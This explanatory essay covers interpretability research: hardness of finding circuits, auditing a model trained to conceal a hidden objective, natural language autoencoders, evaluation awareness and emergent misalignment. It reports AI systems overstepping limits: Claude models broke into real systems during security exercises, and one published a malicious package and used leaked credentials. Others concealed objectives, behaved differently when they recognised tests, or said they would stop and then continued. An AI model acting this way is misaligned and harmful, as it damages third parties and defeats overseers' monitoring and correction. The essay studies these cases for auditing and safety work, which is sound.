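Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every challenge?" We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running the circuit and the network once each and comparing their outputs. To check it on all inputs, we have to rule out any input on which they disagree, which is itself a hard search problem. Most computer scientists therefore expect the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ to be harder than anything in NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

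#P is the corresponding class for counting. Researchers counted every explanation of a tiny XOR network, but the #P result implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can count the sufficient circuits of every network.

### Counting the candidates

A network with 20 hidden neurons has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate circuits, because each neuron is either in a circuit or out of it. Of these candidates, 21,699 have between one and five neurons. A laptop could test all the candidates on one combination of input values almost instantly. But if the network has 20 inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are also 2²⁰ possible combinations, and testing every candidate on every combination would take about 1.1 trillion runs.

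There are about 3.1 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten of the modular addition network's 512 neurons, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 10,000 years.

A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 names, but a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly without trying each order. But if a problem about networks is NP-hard, no fast algorithm can solve it for every network unless P = NP.

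### Approximations and easier questions

Researchers would often accept a circuit that is nearly as small as possible, but Adolfi and colleagues show that finding one is also hard in general. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. These limits also apply to algorithms that use randomness or give wrong answers in a small share of cases. The same holds for finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output in the required way. The problem remains hard for shallow networks.

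The definitions require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly. A researcher who accepts a circuit that reproduces 87% of a score difference is solving a different problem, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs for future work.

The quasi-minimal question, the fourth in the table, is much easier. An algorithm can start with the whole network and delete neurons one at a time. If deleting every neuron would change the output, the output must first change at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron deleted at that step is necessary to it. A network of 512 neurons needs at most 512 deletions.

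Deleting neurons one at a time in the same way, until any further single deletion would change the output, can fail to produce a minimal circuit because neurons can cancel each other out. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting either one changes the output, so the procedure keeps both, but deleting both together changes nothing. Ruling out such cases requires considering groups of neurons, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

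A popular automated method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes components one at a time when doing so makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why they return circuits that are interesting but contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

Other questions are also manageable. An efficient algorithm can find all the neurons that are strongly active on every example of a concept and on none of a set of counterexamples. Checking whether a network's output on a given input stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a chosen set H is hard in general, but the running time grows exponentially only with the size of H. If H has ten neurons, there are at most 1,024 removals to test, however large the network. This check could help researchers study backup components like the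 ones in GPT-2 small.

### From all networks to trained ones

One might use these results to argue that reverse-engineering a deployed model is hopeless:

1. No efficient method answers these questions correctly for every network.
2. Trained networks are among all networks.
3. Therefore, no efficient method is guaranteed to answer them for trained networks.

The first premise holds for the hard questions if P ≠ NP. Cryptography separately supports a similar premise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard assumptions, some networks can hide properties from any efficient inspector, in certain cases even one who has all the weights and training data. The second premise is obviously true.

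However, the conclusion follows only if we read it narrowly. The premises show that there is no guarantee for all networks that would also cover trained ones. They don't rule out a method that always works on trained networks but fails on others.

The sum problem has easy cases of this kind. In the list 3, 5, 11, 22, each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. We can reach 27 by starting from the largest number and taking whatever still fits. 22 fits and leaves 5, 11 is too large, and 5 completes the sum. This method works for every list with this property, although the general problem is NP-complete. The argument counts against interpretability only if we add the premise that training produces hard cases.

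Trained networks may be easier to analyze than the worst case. Training can reach only networks that can be found with fairly little computation. Worst-case difficulty also often doesn't predict difficulty in practice. Satisfiability solvers handle many large industrial problems, and researchers can use them to find local sufficient circuits, because that problem is NP-complete and can therefore be translated into satisfiability. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a structure that makes searches easier. For example, a network might have many redundant circuits, so even a crude search could find one, although it would then be harder to know which others it had missed.

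However, they think the evidence so far weighs against such helpful structure, because existing methods often disagree and return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is only moderate, since the methods may be poor and some of their disagreements come from differences in how people measure success. Still, we can't assume that typical cases are easy, because cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard for almost every randomly generated case.

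Trained networks are also a biased sample of all possible networks. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a related fear that methods known to work only from experience will stop working when people face a superintelligent system.

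Neither side has settled whether training produces easy cases. Settling this would require finding a property that trained networks share and proving that it makes the search easy or leaves it hard. The complexity results rule out a universal procedure for these exact questions, but they leave open how much a more limited one could do.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC, whose AlgZoo networks have resisted explanation, hopes that good explanations always exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained language model is a coincidence in this sense, because random weights would almost never predict text so well.

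The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes the idea precise for logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates acting on bits. It considers reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an efficient verification algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

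- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

P is very unlikely to hold by chance, even for small n. When n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would then expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and π could contain this explanation. Under the conjecture, every circuit with P has some explanation that V can check, even if the reason is much less obvious.

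An early version used circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could have accepted those without any explanation after trying a few random inputs. Property P avoids this problem because, for large n, a few inputs that break the pattern could be too rare to find by sampling.

The 99% also matters because if V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every "no" answer to a problem in NP also has a short proof, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC's version allows V to accept some circuits that lack P, so acceptance is evidence for P but doesn't prove it.

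The conjecture remains unproved. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated it in 2023 but by early 2025 had not worked on it directly for some time. ARC's confidence in its whole programme rests partly on the conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

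Other researchers have since worked on the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that a weak form of it implies arbitrarily stronger ones under a plausible additional assumption. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) extends the discussion to neural networks.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee reverse-engineering in the usual sense, because a person might not be able to follow an explanation that V can check. The conjecture also doesn't cover how to find π, which might be as hard as any of the searches above.

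### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC's answer to the second problem is to look for the explanation during training. Its related matching sampling principle concerns estimates of a network's average output. If one runs the network on N random inputs, the expected squared error is

(variance of the output) / N

According to the principle, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate in the same time, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's list of parameters. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the estimate must do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

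The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adds a version in which the explanation must also be findable. For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that uses the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor longer. E would follow the training run and extend the explanation as T adds structure to the weights. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a network would take twice as much computation as training it alone.

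ARC wants to observe a network's structure as it forms during training, which would avoid part of the worst-case problem. Winer writes that this is because analysing finished weights would be hopeless if someone had deliberately obscured them. But he says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

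In December 2026, ARC reported a setback for a stronger version of the principle. As N grows, the errors from sampling shrink in proportion to 1/N, so their sum is infinite. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always improves slightly faster, so that its errors have a finite sum. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, which makes the main conjecture very likely false. They verified the counterexample with the proof-checking language Lean.

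The stronger version would have been useful in practice because "has a finite sum of errors" is an exact criterion, whereas "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimates that met it. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only slight evidence against the original principle, which the counterexample doesn't refute, and they found estimates with finite sums for several specific problems. The result also leaves the no-coincidence conjecture open, although it shows that a plausible belief of this kind can turn out to be false once someone states it exactly.

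### A theory of typical networks

The worst case would matter less if researchers could describe what training usually produces. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Estimating the outputs of untrained random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

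*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a broader approach, a "learning mechanics" that would derive important properties of trained networks from the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The paper describes the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Its evidence comes from simplified networks with exact solutions, the behaviour of very wide or deep networks, and regularities across many systems. The emerging theory is meant to predict average cases accurately rather than bound the worst case.

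Such a theory might identify a property that trained networks share and that makes them easier to explain, which the argument about trained networks lacks. But it would mostly predict coarse statistics. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any one molecule, and a theory of training might similarly predict a model's loss without identifying the circuit behind a particular answer. According to the paper, the theory would also probably fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. Even if a method were proven to work on 99% of networks trained in a certain way, a developer would still have to show that their network isn't in the other 1%.

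## When a finding about a model's internals carries a conclusion

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and explain why one misbehaved, long before anyone can prove what training usually produces. Some now support their conclusions with findings about activations, along with test scores and transcripts. We can judge how much such a finding contributes by setting it aside and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. If it doesn't, the finding carries the conclusion.

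Whether a conclusion rests on a finding about a model's internals depends on the conclusion's exact wording. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files, and a probe indicates that the agent's activations contained the information that the user needed those files. The log is enough to establish that the agent deleted the files, but the claim that the agent represented them as needed depends on the probe.

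Testing whether a conclusion still holds without a finding can mislead in two ways. First, if two findings each support the conclusion well enough, removing either one changes nothing, just as disabling one of two redundant nodes can leave a network's output unchanged. We then have to remove both to see whether internal evidence mattered. Second, a finding may lead investigators to better evidence that replaces it. The finding then helped them reach the conclusion, even though the conclusion no longer depends on it.

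### A model with a planted secret

The evidence is easiest to judge when someone knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

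The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The winning teams used SAEs, adversarial conversations and searches of the training data. The training data was probably the most important. An odd habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe is easy to notice, but it is harder to find out what the model's odd habits have in common. The synthetic documents in the training data practically state it, so a team that had found them did not need any SAE feature to support its conclusion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data.

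In a later experiment, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating text. A developer auditing its own model can search the training data directly, but this won't help if the objective emerged during training and no document describes it.

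### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that could find such an objective without the documents. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, translates activations into English and back, using two modified copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers record the activations h at one token, in a layer usually past the middle of the model.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z, typically a few short paragraphs.
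3. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads only z, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its final activations into an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

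FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of a passage. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs show little sign of a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions, so most of the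 useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers can also edit a description and observe the effect on the model. Let Δ be the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and the original text. They add it to the activations as

h̃ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

They tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the rhyming couplet that earlier work had used to study planning. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the model more likely to output that word.

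A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a token at the end of the formula, and the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit added nothing about odd answers, so it seems to have altered how the model represented the rule instead of directly promoting a response. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

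### Fluent descriptions with invented details

Like any language model, a verbalizer can write plausible things that are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one wrote that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle the passage never named.

To study such errors, the researchers had another model extract the descriptions' claims about the text and check them. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the reconstructions improved.

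These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. An auditor usually wants to know things that can't be checked this way, such as whether the model suspected a trick. The verbalizer may also add details that the activations don't contain. If the activations encode only that a request looks artificial, the verbalizer might add that the model feels manipulated, because those ideas often occur together in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public introduction to the method, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than these checks can support.

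Auditors also have to choose which tokens to examine, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Covering every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of explanation.

### Auditing without the documents

To test whether NLAs help in practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from the auditing game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general data that did not include the synthetic documents, and gave them to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent won if it established that the model had learned that reward-model biases are a documented phenomenon.

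Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of its activations, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

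The agent's conclusion in these runs depended on the NLA evidence, without which it would have had only a list of strange habits and many possible explanations. When agents could search the data containing the synthetic documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they could also search data from the later stages of training, they mostly looked there and did worse, and the NLA helped again. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in any condition, so its contribution was to connect them.

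The benchmark still gave the auditors help they wouldn't have in a real investigation, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward model. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it had implicitly learned the documents' content even though they weren't in its own training data. A developer auditing a real model would start from a copy too, but this makes it harder to tell how much of the NLA's output came from the activations and how much from what the verbalizer had already learned.

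A planted secret may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference between their activations on the first few tokens of random text revealed that subject, and adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the training data. A trait that develops over long, varied training might leave no such trace. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, which makes success less dependent on the quirks of one model, although the behaviours in these models were also implanted.

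### Two puzzles in Claude Opus 4.6

Real models have no answer key, so investigators have to check an internal finding some other way. Two cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 show how differently this can turn out.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, while references to other languages stayed near zero. In one, "Russian" appeared before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

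The NLA was valuable here because its descriptions suggested where to look. Once the search found the faulty examples, the descriptions mattered much less, because the examples were direct evidence of a cause that would produce this behaviour. The strongest test of whether they caused it would be to retrain the model without them.

In the other puzzle, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript could suspect that the model was trying to deceive the user, or that it had worked out the answer itself and ignored the tool, and these explanations call for different remedies.

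NLA descriptions supported the second explanation. They indicated that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result, and they referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph also supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 appeared in it while the model read the original problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 492. The conclusion depends on this internal evidence because the transcript fits both explanations. But it covers only one calculation, and the references to deception are somewhat hard to reconcile with it. The researchers interpret them as the model registering the discrepancy.

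### Representing a test without mentioning it

Evaluation awareness matters more for safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In 2025, Anthropic examined this possibility in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing activation directions associated with being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, according to its system card, the safety report published with it.

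A claim about the model's good behaviour depends on this evidence. Transcripts could show that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was in a test, but not whether recognising the test made it behave better. Changing the model's internal representation of being tested addresses that question. The increase in bad behaviour still has to exceed what unrelated directions of the same strength cause, and the directions might represent more than testing, such as a general sense that a situation is artificial or dangerous.

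Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to study whether a model can represent that it is being tested without mentioning it. They chose 50 random tokens from each response, obtained an NLA description for each token, and had another model judge whether each description referred to a test. They flagged any transcript with at least one positive judgement. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge model on 97% of them.

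The method flags a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 tokens, so it is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, it would flag about 5% of transcripts, so its results need to be compared with its rate on ordinary use. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, it flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never said that it was being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% on users' conversations.

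No one can observe directly what the model represents about its situation, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than on real use.
- It rose in all six evaluations they tried when they added a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. They had computed this direction separately, by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not.
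- It stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic. For example, they turned a formal chemistry question into a chatty request from someone in a laboratory. Several of these differences were within the noise.

The steering check is partly circular. The researchers added a direction to the activations and then read those activations with the NLA, so the result shows that the NLA can detect this direction. The rewritten prompts are more independent evidence because they change only the text.

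Almost all the evidence that Opus 4.6 represented those seven evaluations as tests comes from the NLA results. These results don't establish that recognising the tests changed the model's behaviour, a separate question that the Sonnet 4.5 experiment addressed.

The measure also combines several things that could be separated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model may recognise a familiar type of problem without representing that someone is assessing it. The frequencies are not probabilities either. On a test in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, fewer transcripts were flagged from the NLA descriptions than from the model's own words, partly because random samples can miss a short remark. If the remark occupied 2% of a response, 50 random tokens would miss it about 36% of the time. But NLA descriptions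 of tokens right next to the remark often didn't mention a test either, and the researchers have not explained why.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Some findings about a model's internals don't require a readable description of a single activation. In OpenAI's best-known case, researchers began by comparing two versions of the same model. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. It was unclear why training on insecure code would affect so much other behavior.

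*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposed that the training activates a type of character the model had already learned to imitate. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), the researchers first looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between the models before and after training. They then steered the model with each one and sampled many responses to find the features that changed its behaviour. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was particularly effective. Strengthening it increased misalignment, and suppressing it made already misaligned models less so.

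Developers can usually tell that a model has become misaligned by asking it questions and reading the answers, without using the feature. But the feature sometimes predicted that a training procedure would produce misalignment before the researchers' sampling tests had detected any. A developer who stopped training at that point would be acting on internal evidence alone. If the developer instead continued training in a safe setting, the model's later behaviour could confirm or refute the warning.

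The explanation also depends on the feature, because the bad answers alone are compatible with the model having learned many separate harmful habits. A single feature that switches the behaviour on and off is much better evidence for a shared cause. Strengthening the feature would be weaker evidence by itself, since a large enough intervention might make almost any model misbehave. Suppressing it in a misaligned model tests whether the existing behaviour depends on it.

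In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on four other models, all open-weight. Steering individual features produced misalignment in up to 62% of responses from well-behaved models, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. The harmful training also suppressed features connected with safety and with being an assistant, so a toxic character is probably only part of the change. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to the causal features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

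A feature found by comparing models after training might describe a change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore identified a set of persona directions before any harmful training, and compared interventions on that set with interventions on random sets of the same size. Both steps make the shared-cause explanation more convincing.

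### Auditing with neurons, and knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Researchers can also compare a model's neurons before and after training, though they still disagree on whether neurons are the right units to study. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to have backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They found that the training reused functions that neurons already had, which fits the evidence on personas. They also built auditing methods that search the weights for such changes.

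Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. If a developer only needs to flag harmful requests and already has a good classifier, the neuron evidence fails the load-bearing test, because removing it would not affect the decision. Neurons are more useful when nobody has labelled examples, or when an auditor doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is and so can't train a classifier for it.

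Examining neurons may be most informative for unlearning, which means training a model to lose some of its knowledge. Developers might use unlearning to remove hazardous facts from a model before releasing its weights. The usual test is to question the model on the subject and check whether its accuracy falls. But accuracy would also fall if the model still had the facts and stopped stating them.

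Shone and Dunlap studied public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to find out how the unlearning methods had lowered accuracy. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They liken the mechanism to a backdoor. Roughly, the forbidden subject triggers a change in behaviour, while much of the machinery for recalling the facts remains.

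Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten certain information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts produced different results. If a prompt recovers a supposedly deleted fact, that is enough to show the fact is not gone, without examining the model's internals. Internal evidence matters more when known prompts fail to recover the fact, or when a developer wants to know which part of a method failed. But an auditor who finds no trace of the knowledge inside the model has not shown that it is gone.

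### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The most consequential test of these methods came after Claude models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three cases in which models reached the internet during security exercises and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much longer assessment.

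Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant breaks into a target to retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. The models had often written this in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

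In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. During the incident, it repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

Much of the evidence against taking those statements at face value came from experiments on text. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence that way after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs but interpreted them differently in context.

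Anthropic also edited the transcript and ran the model again from selected points. Adding stronger evidence of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued with its actions about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. When told outright in a message that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since.

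The internal evidence addresses the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 represented doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where the model described its environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions contained some indication that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation.

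Anthropic says these results "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, and even this depends on how one interprets the NLAs. In one description, "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded. That could mean that the model represented the payment page as outside the exercise, or just that the page had loaded successfully.

The verbalizer might also supply the judgement of "real" itself, using details of the page encoded in the activation. It starts as a copy of a model like the one it describes, and it sees one activation without the rest of the transcript. The separate copies of Mythos 5 were in a somewhat similar position, and they judged most outputs to be real when they saw them in isolation. A good comparison would be to run the same NLA on exercises that really were simulated. If its descriptions called those exercises real nearly as often, the 19%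 would mean little.

Anthropic also applied NLAs to the answers the model gave when someone interrupted the transcript with a question. Of 2,430 answers that described the model's actions as harmless, 103 (4%) had NLA outputs with stable signs of rationalisation, including the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

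The second incident allowed a slightly better comparison. An internal research model had broken into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. When Anthropic asked whether it would proceed if its target were real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of these it went on with the task anyway. NLAs gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and reliable signs in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. We would expect this if the signal were related to continuing. However, the signal is rare, and at a rate of 10 in 210, a comparison group of 15 answers would contain no cases by chance almost half the time.

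For Mythos 5, the load-bearing test gives different answers depending on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Without the internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It harmed real systems in pursuit of its task | Record of its actions | Stands |
| It could recognise signs of a real system | Separate copies judging each output | Stands |
| Greater doubt did not reliably stop it | Edited transcripts | Stands |
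| Its stated confidence was unreliable | Contradictory answers to questions | Stands |
| It represented doubts that it did not write down | T-lens and NLAs | Loses most of its support |

Some behavioural evidence bears on the last conclusion. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the model's reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The wording of the question could also explain the difference.

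Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of its fictional target. The conclusions about this behaviour come from the model's written reasoning, its answers and edited transcripts. The model wrote openly that the site was real and assumed that it had permission. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a banner forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. An NLA would probably have added little to these findings.

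Better internal evidence could still have been useful in the Mythos 5 case. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, run on the transcript afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The rate rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A reliable measure of what the model represents could also help, but the results from Mythos 5 are too uncertain to provide one. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

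### What the stronger cases have in common

The most convincing findings start from a specific hypothesis. They compare cases where the effect should appear with cases where it shouldn't, change something inside the model, and check the result by another method. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Hypothesis | Comparison | Internal intervention | Another source of evidence |
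|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Harmful training strengthens an existing character | Models before and after training; random directions | Strengthening and suppressing features | Similar results in four other models |
| Awareness of tests in Opus 4.6 | The model represents tests it does not mention | Real use and more realistic prompts | Steering towards and away from "test" | Partial, since the tools read the same activations |
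| The wrong tool result | The model reuses its own earlier answer | None reported | None reported | Attribution graph |
| Unstated doubts in Mythos 5 | The model represents the environment as possibly real | Matched text for the T-lens | None reported | Two tools and some of its answers point the same way |

A specific hypothesis matters most with tools that produce a lot of text. An investigator who reads hundreds of descriptions will probably find some that mention deception or doubt. The descriptions are much more informative if, before reading them, the investigator predicts which phrase will appear, at which tokens, and how often it will appear elsewhere.

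The second method should be able to contradict the first when the first is wrong. An NLA and an SAE use the same activations, so a misleading pattern in them could affect both. Evidence from training data, realistic changes to a prompt or behaviour on new tasks is more independent. This is one reason finding the mistranslated training examples was persuasive.

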